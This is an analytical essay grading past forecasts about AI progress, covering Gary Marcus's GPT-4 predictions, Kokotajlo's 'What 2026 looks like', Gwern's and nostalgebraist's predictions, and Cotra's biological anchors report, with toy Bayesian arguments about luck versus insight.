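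6. Alignment, meaning getting a system to do what people want, would remain a critical unsolved problem, and people would discover concealed bias "within days or months." The part about bias has a deadline of sorts. OpenAI acknowledged various biases on the day of release, which settles the matter except for the word "concealed." The broader claim was right too, even though GPT-4 responded to forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did. Alignment is still unsolved.

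7. Large language models would turn out to be at most part of the solution to AGI, and scaling would help "only to a point." Within a decade the field would shift toward combining them with other techniques, and historians writing in 2043 would agree that it had overemphasized them at first. Nobody could have scored this in 2023. The only usable deadline is the end of 2032, and even then people will argue about which techniques count as "other."

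In *GPT-5 and irrational exuberance*, written a few weeks after the release, Marcus wrote that none of these predictions had proved incorrect. In 2025 he reused the list almost word for word in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5* and said he had been "right on the money." His claim is close to fair for the flaws he named. Five of the seven predictions held at release, at least in the parts that were due. The fourth was doubtful, and it was too early to judge the seventh.

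Most of these predictions were easy, though. Marcus forecast that known flaws would persist to some unstated degree, and a scaling believer could have agreed with nearly all of it. Scott Alexander, for example, turned down a bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that Marcus could find reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day, because he also expected Marcus to find them. The predictions therefore show that Marcus understood how language models fail, but give little reason to think he understood it better than his opponents. A forecast of how often GPT-4 would make up a fact, or what it would score on an exam, would have been much more informative. He made no forecast about exams, so the bar exam result counts neither for nor against him.

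When GPT-4 was released, Marcus judged it much as he had said he would. "GPT-4 is amazing, and GPT-4 is a failure," he wrote in *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures*. He thought it was quantitatively but not qualitatively better than GPT-3.5, and that the limitations section of OpenAI's report read like a repeat of his 2022 essay.

### What language researchers expected

In a 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, only 17% of language researchers had confidence in scaling up existing techniques. This result can look like a collective forecast that GPT-4 proved wrong. Respondents' guesses about the survey's results were further off on this question than on any other.

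But someone who rejects such a sweeping proposition claims only that at least one important problem will need something new, however much computing power and data this century brings. To refute that, GPT-4 would have had to solve every important problem, and it was still making up facts. Even if systems in some later decade solved them all, people would argue about whether newer training methods count, because the question refers to techniques that were "established" in mid-2022.

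Half the respondents thought that explicit representations of language structure, based on linguistic theory, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% thought the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. These claims are just as open-ended, but GPT-4 made them less plausible. It beat the best specialized systems on every academic benchmark in OpenAI's main comparison except DROP, which combines reading comprehension with arithmetic. That exception was at least the kind of case these respondents had in mind, because the system that beat GPT-4 on DROP, by 88.4 to 80.9, had a way of linking the numbers and names in a passage built in by its designers.

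Michael and colleagues also asked about an "NLP winter," a fall of at least 50% from the peak in funding and jobs for natural language processing (NLP), which here means research and development on any software that handles human language. Of the respondents, 30% expected one within ten years, most of them only weakly, and 62% expected one within thirty. This is a better forecast than the question about scaling because it has a number and a deadline. The ten-year version runs until 2032, so GPT-4 couldn't settle it either. A winter wouldn't necessarily vindicate the skeptics, since the field could also shrink if a few rich companies monopolized it or if it merged with the rest of AI.

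Seventy-two percent thought the field focused too much on scaling, which was the answer closest to a complaint about scaling itself. This is a judgment about priorities, and a researcher who expected scaling to work might still think this, for instance because large companies were already paying for it.

### How the arguments stood after GPT-4

Skeptics did worst when they named a specific task that they said a model trained on text couldn't do. In an appendix, Bender and Koller had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals," saw it fail, and argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. By the time they presented the paper in July 2020, GPT-3 could usually add three-digit numbers. Aschenbrenner points out in a footnote that GPT-4 could easily reason about physical interactions like LeCun's table example a year after LeCun gave it. GPT-4 is an imperfect test of LeCun's claim, because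 it also accepts images and OpenAI didn't disclose its training data.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, made a similar mistake, but more cautiously. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, part of an exchange with Alexander, he considered whether each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before and answered "Perhaps, though I doubt it." *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 got Marcus's earlier prompts right, although by then the prompts were public and could have been in its training text. Pinker had also said that success wouldn't show that GPT was approaching AGI, and GPT-4's correct answers don't count against that opinion.

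Marcus's remark about diminishing returns was half right. He had said scaling was faltering on measures that included reasoning and common sense, but GPT-4 clearly improved on GPT-3.5 in tests of both. Its score rose from 57.1% to 92% on grade-school word problems, and from 85.5% to 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events.

He had also named truthfulness, and there the evidence favors him. Before OpenAI tuned it on human feedback, GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can reject false statements that sound familiar. The large improvement came with the tuning. This counts against a strict version of the scaling hypothesis, but it doesn't support Marcus's remedy, because tuning on human feedback adds no symbols or explicit rules of reasoning to the network.

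Chollet's argument held up best in 2023. By his figures, GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC and GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, scored only about 5%, even though models had become far better at exams in between. But this weakness also disappeared quickly. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored about 76%, and Chollet accepted that it could adapt to tasks it hadn't seen before. The result counts against the claim that language models could never do this, but not against Chollet's view that making them larger wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering. His complaint about efficiency also stands, since these models still learn from far more text than any person could read.

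No result from GPT-4 could have settled whether it understands anything in Bender and Koller's sense. They define understanding as a link to what a speaker intends and hold that a system can produce the right words without it, as the octopus does in small talk. Marcus's "genuine comprehension" has a similar problem, because he never said what score or error rate would show that a model had it.

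## The case that it was one lucky bet

On a third view, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were poor tests of anyone's judgment, though believers and skeptics both treat them as tests. The believers made one bet, that models would keep improving as they grew, and it paid off repeatedly because each later success depended on the same trend. Many groups had strong opinions about AI, and people now remember this one because the trend it bet on continued.

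Gwern, a leading believer, comes close to granting that the believers made only one bet. *scaling hypothesis revisited*, written two years after GPT-3, says that the curves still hadn't bent and that "it is still May 2020." If everything since then was a continuation of GPT-3, ten successes on a believer's list may amount to only one.

### Ten hits or one

We can illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers. Suppose that before looking at a group's record, we give it a 20% chance of having an informational edge, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose a group with an edge gets a typical yes-or-no forecast right with probability 0.8, and a group without one with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, each correct forecast then multiplies the odds of an edge by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6.

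Ten correct forecasts multiply the odds by 1.6 ten times, or by about 110 in total. Odds of 1 to 4 become about 27 to 1, so the chance of an edge rises from 20% to about 96%.

This works only if the ten forecasts are independent, meaning that the success of one doesn't make the others more likely. Suppose all ten follow from a single trend. Being right about the trend multiplies the odds by 1.6. If the trend continues, all ten forecasts come true whether the group was informed or lucky, so they don't change the odds any further. The odds end at 1.6 to 4, a 29% chance that the group was informed.

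| Independent hits | Odds multiplied by | Chance of an edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 51% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 72% |
| 10 | 110 | 96% |

Real forecasting records fall somewhere between a single bet and a set of independent ones. Better exam scores and better computer code both depend on scaling, but either could have lagged for its own reasons. Anyone who cites a long list of the believers' successes should therefore say how many separate things had to go right.

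Misses matter more than hits. With the same invented numbers, a wrong forecast multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, which cancels about two correct ones. A group with ten independent hits and three independent misses ends up at 64%, compared with 96% if the misses were left out.

### Who gets remembered

Suppose that twenty groups each back a different idea about AI, that each idea has an independent one-in-ten chance of working, and that nobody has any special knowledge. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so at least one group succeeds about 88% of the time. Its members will have genuine old essays and emails showing that they believed in the idea all along, even though they knew no more than the other groups.

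Eliezer Yudkowsky, the rationalist community's most influential writer and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, similarly wrote in 2021 that somebody can always draw a straight line in hindsight, "once they know which graph to draw." Gwern gave examples of trends that had stopped, and few people now ask who bet on them. Go programs that relied on tree search alone had stalled below the level of human champions, and support vector machines, once a leading method of pattern recognition, never solved the image-recognition test ImageNet.

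Selection also favors overconfident people. A critic of Yudkowsky, reflecting later on their post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, observed that one way to be early is to be too confident. A researcher who gave scaling a 30% chance in 2018 may have been better calibrated than one who was certain, but was less likely to build a career on it.

The selection argument has a limit, though, because a win is still some evidence that the winner was better informed. Suppose an informed group's idea had a 40% chance of working and any other group's had a 10% chance. Success would then multiply the odds that a group was informed by four, however many other groups had tried. But knowing who won doesn't justify generous starting odds. If only one group in twenty was informed, each would start at odds of 1 to 19, and a win would raise them to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%.

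### What the same community got wrong

OpenAI's early bet was more on reinforcement learning than on text. As Gwern described the plan in 2020, simple reinforcement learning on top of large networks would lead to general abilities, which would bring in money for more compute. OpenAI Five learned to play the video game Dota 2, and Dactyl learned to control a robot hand. Both projects worked, and Brockman said of OpenAI Five that the team kept waiting to hit a wall and never seemed to. But the general abilities came from models trained to predict web text.

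Compute alone doesn't explain GPT-3's range of abilities. Training it took only about twice as much compute as OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had mastered Go a few years earlier. Someone who believed only in scale would have had trouble predicting which project would produce a system that could write and translate.

Researchers working on AI safety also planned for reinforcement learning. DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) splits the problem of getting AI to follow a user's intentions into two parts, learning what the user would reward and training an agent to earn that reward. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced a research agenda, includes among its open problems how to train "reinforcement learners" whose actions people can assess. This work was still useful, since OpenAI later tuned GPT-4 on human feedback, though only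 after the main training.

MIRI itself had expected little from neural networks. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that they had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years, though he added that this alone didn't support any particular conclusion. That year he also debated the economist Robin Hanson. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to arrive gradually, like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky pictured a small team with a few deep insights building "a brain in a box in a basement."

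*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* collects this and earlier forecasts. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010, and in 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. The post's author calls the examples cherry-picked, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate, and notes that Yudkowsky was only about 20 in 1999. The basement forecast is the most relevant because it is nearly the opposite of the scaling hypothesis. Hanson had put more weight on computing power and data, although he hadn't foreseen deep learning either.

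MIRI later hedged, leaving room for deep learning without really betting on it. MIRI (2016) announced that half its team would spend most of their time on machine learning for at least a year. A talk from the same year, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), called it "plausible" that future AGI would have much in common with existing systems. The record is thinner from 2018 because MIRI decided to keep new research private by default, as its *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) explained. According to *How I’m thinking about GPT-N*, MIRI eventually shifted its attention to transformers, the type of network behind GPT, because of OpenAI's work.

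Gwern has defended Yudkowsky by arguing that he objected to neural networks mainly because nobody could see how they reached their decisions, so they would be very hard to make safe. Yudkowsky did write this in 2008, and it is a different claim from saying they wouldn't work. But Gwern also conceded that both of them, and nearly everyone else in the community who had looked at neural networks back then, got the timing wrong.

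Yudkowsky wasn't a scaling believer, so none of this counts against Sutskever or Amodei, but it does count against the broader claim that the Bay Area rationalist community predicted GPT. Members of that community disagreed about how much to expect from deep learning, and crediting all of them with the winners' forecasts repeats the selection error. Even some people close to OpenAI were late to the idea. Andrej Karpathy, one of its founding members, said in a remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that he realized the importance of scale when the GPT-3 paper came out, and that in 2011 he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times as big.

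The community also disagreed about how soon much more powerful AI would arrive. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a 2025 post, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, of promoting bad timelines. Commenters replied that people had erred in both directions, and they still disagreed about whether his expectations had proved more accurate than the funder's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast.

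### The quarrel over who had expected GPT-3

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued in public about which of them GPT-3 had surprised. The argument grew out of a disagreement about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, and the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in one. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript from that September, Yudkowsky replied that a small change in design can make a huge difference to what a system can do, and gave the example that chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has but don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

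GPT-3 fit both Christiano's view and Yudkowsky's. Christiano saw it as continuing a trend. Yudkowsky thought its generality was "weirdly shallow," but he also noted how many abilities had seemed to appear at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He then wrote that the sort of person convinced by Christiano's argument was the sort who got "caught flatfooted by AlphaGo and GPT-3."

Christiano called this bluster. He said GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's, and he offered to bet on anything Yudkowsky liked. But he admitted that it was hard to say who had been wrong when neither had stated predictions beforehand. Yudkowsky softened a little and ranked Christiano above most of the people he had in mind, but still insisted that forecasters have to state their predictions in advance, preferably in public. He gave Amodei some credit for doing so with GPT-2 and GPT-3, though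 he didn't cite a document.

One reader plotted results on Penn Treebank, an old test of text prediction, and estimated that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern replied that nobody had known what such a score would mean in practice, and asked for a link to anyone who in 2018 had predicted few-shot learning at roughly the right model size, but the reader had none. Another reader checked Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Before news of AlphaGo came out, the median forecast there gave AI about a 30% chance of beating a top Go player in 2016. The site had no good question about GPT-3, and this reader concluded that the data were too sparse to settle the argument.

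If two theories give an event the same probability, the event doesn't change the odds between them. GPT-3 may have been more informative than that, but we can't tell without dated forecasts from either man. Both were probably sincere, so the episode is a warning about how easily a result can feel expected once it has happened.

They did better when they looked ahead, finding one event, an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which they gave clearly different probabilities. Christiano also predicted that powerful systems would learn mostly by imitating people on short tasks, and then from a smaller amount of feedback on longer ones. This fairly describes much of what happened over the next few years, though he had helped develop such methods himself.

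### Why it may have been more than luck

Scaling had more evidence behind it than the lottery comparison allows, since that comparison assumes all twenty ideas looked equally good beforehand. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI had stalled for lack of affordable computing power, and he expected affordable computers to rival the human brain in the 2020s. Baidu published an early paper on scaling in 2017. Companies richer than OpenAI could read the same evidence. Gwern thought that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had the hardware, money and people to build something like GPT-3 but was too focused on practical, short-term work. OpenAI needed judgment to back scaling when richer companies didn't, even if it had no special information.

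Correlated successes aren't a sign of luck either. An astronomer with the right theory of orbits will predict one eclipse after another, and each eclipse is a new test of the theory. The scaling hypothesis faced at least two such tests, from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because the gains from scale could have fallen below the trend at either step. The believers therefore deserve credit for more than one success, though for far fewer than the number of benchmarks on which scores rose.

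One success can also multiply the odds of an edge by much more than the 1.6 in the earlier calculation, which assumes that a group without an edge had a 50% chance of being right about the trend. If that chance was really 10%, one success would multiply the odds by 8 and raise the probability of an edge from 20% to 67%. GPT-3 surprised even Gwern, so a low figure isn't absurd. But the 80% chance assumed for an informed group may be too high, since Amodei recalls being only about 50% confident in 2019. With 50% for an informed group and 10% for a lucky one, the probability of an edge is 56%. The case for an edge therefore depends heavily on how unlikely the trend's continuation looked in 2019, which nobody measured.

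A small laboratory can't afford to train twenty very large models, whereas anyone can post twenty predictions online and lose nothing when nineteen fail. This makes it harder to dismiss OpenAI as one group that tried everything and now talks only about what worked. But twenty groups could each have made one expensive bet, with only the winner getting attention. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* adds that some Open Philanthropy advisers earned outsized returns by betting that AI would progress faster than markets expected. Beating the market is better evidence than an essay, but these profits came from the same trend, and investors who lost money are less likely to be cited.

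One critic of the post on Yudkowsky's forecasts argued that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, since people with spotless records have mostly never made a big claim. The post's author replied that an unusually original thinker doesn't necessarily have probabilities that others should adopt. The author's argument is stronger, because a pioneer's record can be a good reason to take the next idea seriously but little help in judging whether its chance of being right is 5% or 90%.

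### What would separate luck from an edge

A fair test would decide who is in the group before looking at the results, and would count every forecast those people made. It would also include questions that don't depend on whether scaling works, such as how companies and governments would react. Gwern, for example, wrongly doubted that GPT-3 would start an arms race.

Forecasts of where a trend will bend are especially useful because, until it bends, someone who always extends it will be right and will look just like someone who understands why it holds. A skilled forecaster should sometimes be able to predict that progress is about to slow, or that one ability will lag behind the others. Over many questions, such a forecaster should also beat plain trend extrapolation.

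The years since GPT-4 provide new questions for testing forecasters. Suppose a group has a 29% chance of having an edge after its one big success, and it then answers ten more questions that are unrelated to one another. Using the invented numbers above, eight right answers would raise that chance to about 73%, and five would lower it to about 4%.

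## Scenario forecasts written from 2019 to 2022 and their scores

Before GPT-4, several people in the rationalist community wrote down what they expected from AI and when. Most gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for them, but many of their claims are specific enough to mark right or wrong. The record should include the writers who did badly as well as the one who became famous for doing well.

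On March 21, 2019, five weeks after GPT-2 came out, a commenter on LessWrong, the community's main forum, guessed that the next model would appear in 2020, have between 100 billion and a trillion parameters, and train on about 400 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 came out in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, and its main source of text was 570 gigabytes after filtering. The commenter also expected the model to learn from pictures and draw them, but GPT-3 could do neither.

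### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of the future one year at a time. He started with 2022, asked what would most plausibly follow in 2023 given that story, and continued this way to 2026. He expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly, and he challenged anyone who later held this against him to produce an equally detailed story from 2021.

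In the story, GPT-3 is obsolete by 2022. The big companies have models trained on both images and text and tuned to work as chatbots, and people pay for them because they are fun. Programmers start chaining several uses of a model into what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies," in which one step might search for a product and another compare prices. In 2023 the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers this within a year or so. In 2024 nobody trains anything substantially bigger, the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the hype begins to fade. The chip shortage eases, and the United States and China fight over chips with export controls. Political campaigns and governments use models for propaganda.

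In the scenario, an AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, and researchers get better answers by letting models run for longer instead of making them bigger. In 2026 AI assistants finally work. Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots and the stock market booms, but economic growth hasn't sped up. Censorship and propaganda have split the internet into rival territories.

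### How the first three years scored

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, a forum post from February 2025, is the most systematic grading. It picks out 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and scores each for correctness: 2 for unambiguously right, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 for unambiguously wrong.

| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Mean mark (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
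| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

The post's totals row lists 8 claims as partly right and 6 as wrong, which is an addition error, and the post gives the mean score as 1.43. The yearly counts give 1.34. Either way, more than half the claims were completely right, and accuracy fell for predictions further into the future.

The grader also rated each claim's difficulty from 1 to 5. A claim got 1 if it was already common knowledge, 2 if it matched expert consensus, 3 if it was speculative but on trend, 4 if it was above trend or oddly detailed, and 5 if there was no trend to go on. Correctness multiplied by difficulty averaged 3.37 out of a possible 10. Dividing that by the mean correctness gives an average difficulty, weighted by correctness, of about 2.4 (2.5 with the corrected mean), which is between expert consensus and speculation on trend.

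*What 2026 looks like* got most of its credit from claims that a well-informed person could have reached by extending public trends. Kokotajlo wrote in it that he was basically using Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of cheaper compute and better algorithms, with adjustments. But he deserves credit for turning those trends into a detailed public story, which hardly anyone else did.

For comparison, the grader cited the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose predictions averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for the combined score in an earlier study. The grader called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. That long horizon makes his scores useless as a baseline. The right baseline would be other AI scenarios from 2021, but the post includes no scores for any.

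The scores are rough, because the grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo, commented on the first version but didn't carefully review every score. Some items, such as "the hype is building," were too vague to be easily proved wrong. Others overlap. Two of the three claims that most impressed the grader were nearly the same, since one said that nobody would train anything substantially bigger in 2024 and the other that the largest run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

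That pair also looked weaker three days after the grading, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. *Contra Alexander's half defence of Bio Anchors* quotes Epoch AI's estimate that the model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. OpenAI presumably did much of that training in 2024. The forecast was about right for the models the public could use that year, but probably at least a factor of two too low for the largest training run.

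Kokotajlo's clearest misses for 2024 were his predictions that chatbots would already have captured most of their potential users and that new chip factories would end the shortage. The grader counted seven new factories opened between 2022 and 2024, of which only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI and none could make the most advanced ones. Alexander's list of misses in Astral Codex Ten adds two events that happened earlier than predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 (predicted for 2024), and an AI first did well against people at Diplomacy in late 2022 (predicted for 2025). The story also mentions "Harris' election" in passing, but Kamala Harris lost in 2024.

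### The last two years

*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) reviews the whole story, including the predictions for 2025 and 2026. Collier went through it with Kokotajlo, so this assessment is less independent than the 2025 grading, but Kokotajlo conceded several mistakes.

His best prediction for these years was the shift from making models bigger to having them reason for longer. In the story, models write out notes before answering, and groups of models check one another's output. Developers later adopted both methods, under the names chain of thought and agent scaffolding. He described them as the obvious next steps from what existed in 2021 and added that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years." AI assistants also started doing useful work when he predicted they would.

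He was wrong about how developers would get there. He expected them to train language models on games, with Diplomacy as the breakthrough, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead. He admitted he should have done more arithmetic on the business side, because having a model process live game video is very expensive and wouldn't bring in much revenue.

The propaganda story was the largest failure because it runs through three years of the scenario. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about it overall, although he thought the true effect was hard to measure. The internet didn't divide into separate ideological systems with their own email and payment services. He also underestimated chatbot use, predicting hundreds of millions of users when the actual number was over a billion.

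Kokotajlo expected that by 2025 better methods would cut the compute needed to train a given model to a tenth of its 2020 level, and that the price of compute would also fall to a tenth. A tenfold improvement over five years is 58% a year. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a 2025 post that uses Epoch AI's data, puts the improvement in compute prices at 35 to 60% a year, so his price forecast was roughly right or a little optimistic. But the same post estimates that training methods become about three times as efficient each year, or more than 200 times over five years. Kokotajlo, who wrote the most famous optimistic forecast of the period, therefore greatly underestimated progress in algorithms.

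Kokotajlo never published a large part of the original forecast. He later explained in a comment on the story that his median date for AGI in 2021 had been around 2029, and that in his unfinished draft for 2027 AI takes over the world. He thought many readers who expected AGI to be decades away had found the published years plausible without noticing where they led. Because the published part was less extraordinary, its accuracy is weaker evidence for the rest than it seems when the story is read as a whole.

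### Gwern's two-year predictions

In May 2022, on GPT-3's second anniversary, Gwern made more than a dozen predictions for the next two years, and he later noted the outcomes of many of them. An outside evaluation appeared in October 2024.

One of the best forecasts was Gwern's, that models would stop growing in parameters. Two months earlier, DeepMind had published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which showed that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. A smaller model trained on more text would do better with the same compute. Gwern concluded that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every word. No company announced a larger dense model in the next two years, though the leading laboratories had mostly stopped publishing sizes. Gwern predicted a change in the trend,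 which extrapolation alone can't do, but the prediction depended on a result that anyone could read by then.

Gwern also expected video to be the next medium that AI would learn to generate, reasoning that the remaining obstacle was computing cost, and thought that whoever managed it probably wouldn't release the model. OpenAI showed its video generator Sora in February 2024, inside the two-year window, and kept the model private. Gwern also predicted that neural networks would take over the analysis of tables of data, and rated that prediction "largely true."

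Other predictions did worse. Gwern expected the largest image models to stop being fooled by specially altered pictures, and later noted that this was still unproven because researchers had moved on. Gwern predicted "no major progress in self-driving cars," but in August 2023 California let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. Gwern also thought China was probably overrated. That held up for the two years in question, but a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was among the releases that convinced many people in early 2025 that AGI was near.

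Gwern predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models and would use them out of sight, for example to rank search results. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its rivals rushed out chatbots of their own. Gwern calls this "the most important wrong prediction" but doesn't regret it, arguing that such shocks are impossible to predict and that even OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to be so popular.

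That excuse covers the date and the trigger, but it doesn't explain why Gwern was so sure that no company would break ranks, especially after making a similar mistake in 2020 about whether GPT-3 would start a race. Gwern had also predicted that there would probably be at least one development nobody expected, and counts ChatGPT as that development. The same event is therefore both the worst miss and a hit, so a count of the hits on a list like this can mislead unless the reader checks each one.

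### Dissent and failure in the same community

*larger language models may disappoint you* (nostalgebraist, 2021) was the most detailed dissent, written by a blogger who ran a GPT-based bot on Tumblr and had read tens of thousands of its posts. nostalgebraist accepted most of the believers' argument, including that a model with a low enough loss would have a large share of human abilities, but thought it was an open question how quickly models would improve as compute grew. If a model needed a hundred more tenfold increases in compute to become noticeably smarter, the theory could be true but have no practical importance.

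Believers answered that GPT-3 was already much smarter than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist doubted that the evidence showed this. A hungry mouse will use whatever abilities it has to reach the food in a maze, but a language model only continues a text, and the text may not make clear what the user wants. So when a larger model does better on a prompt, it may have improved at the task or only at identifying which task the user meant. After fine-tuning, BERT-Large did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the GPT-3 paper's tasks, despite being 500 times smaller. Perhaps scale had mostly made existing abilities easier to bring out.

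Based on ambiguous test results, nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal." They would automate routine language work but remain weak at abstract reasoning relative to their other abilities, and "little will come of it." The prediction was reasonable given those results, but it was wrong. GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at word problems, and later models became excellent at mathematics. Some of that later progress came from new training methods, but nostalgebraist was forecasting what larger models would do and made no exception for such methods.

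nostalgebraist also predicted that GPT-4 would contradict itself "a little less often" than GPT-3 but would still do it. The example was a Harry Potter plot by GPT-3 in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing. GPT-4 did still contradict itself, so the prediction was literally true, but it would have been true of almost any model. nostalgebraist was unusually quick to publish corrections. The draft dates from July 2021, and by November it included a note that early results from a large set of tests had shown some abilities appearing suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. The draft had treated such jumps as almost unheard of.

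The same blogger wrote *gpt-4 prediction* between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The blogger refused to forecast abilities, such as whether GPT-4 would understand Morse code, arguing that such guesses would prove nothing either way. If enough people guessed, someone would get lucky and gain an undeserved reputation for insight. The blogger instead predicted that GPT-4 "won't be very useful" and that, for at least a year after its release, businesses would use it for roughly the same kinds and amounts of work as GPT-3. The blogger's reason was that nobody knew how to use these models, as if OpenAI had discovered nuclear fission and was selling reactors with thousands of unlabeled knobs.

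The post ended by predicting that either OpenAI's projection of dramatic revenue growth or the post's prediction would come true, but not both. OpenAI was then projecting about $1 billion in revenue for 2024, and Collier puts its revenue at more than $2 billion a year by the end of 2023. By that test, the prediction failed within months. Part of it held for longer, since GPT-4 didn't do everything a junior programmer does or transform several industries in its first year. But use was far higher than before. The post had dismissed the chatbot format as a disguise for the underlying difficulty, yet tens of millions of people were happy to use a tool that nobody could fully explain to them.

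Kokotajlo, Gwern and nostalgebraist had very different expectations of the technology, but all three underestimated ChatGPT or its successors as products. In their years of thinking about models, they had given much less thought to customers.

Others in the community were much too optimistic. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (2023) is about its writer's 2020 announcement on Facebook that AGI was one to three years away. The reasoning came partly from Gwern's maxim that a test can prove the presence of an ability but not its absence. People kept saying that GPT-3 couldn't do something, and then somebody would find a prompt that worked. The maxim is sound, but it gives no reason to think that the right prompt would bring out every missing ability.

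Another forum member wrote a timeline in 2022 for 2022 to 2025 that is a closer match to Kokotajlo's essay. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) gives "probably D" to the timeline's forecast that in 2022 a post written almost entirely by AI would get at least 30 upvotes on LessWrong. Kokotajlo made a similar forecast for 2025 with a threshold of 100, and neither he nor Collier could remember it happening. Few people have heard of the other timeline. If several members wrote such forecasts and readers remember only the best, Kokotajlo's score is weaker evidence about the community than about him.

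### The biological anchors report

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted *Draft report on AI timelines*, a quantitative forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her median date was about 2050, but she warned that her estimates were "very much in flux."

Her method has two halves. First she estimated how much compute it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020. Since nobody knew, she used several "anchors" from biology. Most began with the computing power of a human brain, which she put at around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and worked out how much training a network of similar power would need. Another used the total computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them. Then she estimated how quickly the largest training runs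 would grow, counting better algorithms as if they were extra compute:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

Transformative AI becomes affordable in the year when effective compute reaches the requirement.

Nobody can mark the 2050 date yet. The growth rates can be marked, and Scott Alexander did this in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using Epoch AI's data. He treats Cotra's model together with a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson. The two forecasters had effective compute growing 3.6 times a year, and it actually grew 10.7 times. At the first rate a tenfold increase takes 1.8 years, and at the second slightly less than one. Alexander says the whole distance is about twelve powers of ten, which would take roughly 22 years at the forecast rate and 12 at the actual one. (Cotra also expected growth to slow eventually, which pushed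 her date later.)

Most of the gap came from algorithms. The forecast was a gain of 30% a year, while the estimate from Epoch's data is 200%, a tripling. Without the algorithmic gains, physical compute grew by a factor of about 2.8 a year in the forecast and 3.6 in reality. Algorithms therefore account for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which the models did not include.

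Cotra did well on spending. She expected a single training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, when the most expensive runs in 2020 had cost a few million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million, according to a comment on *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*. Cotra was forecasting growth of more than a hundredfold, so missing by a factor of 2.5 is very good. She expected spending to double about every two years after that, which already looks low. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That figure covers much more than one training run, but it's hard to reconcile with such slow growth.

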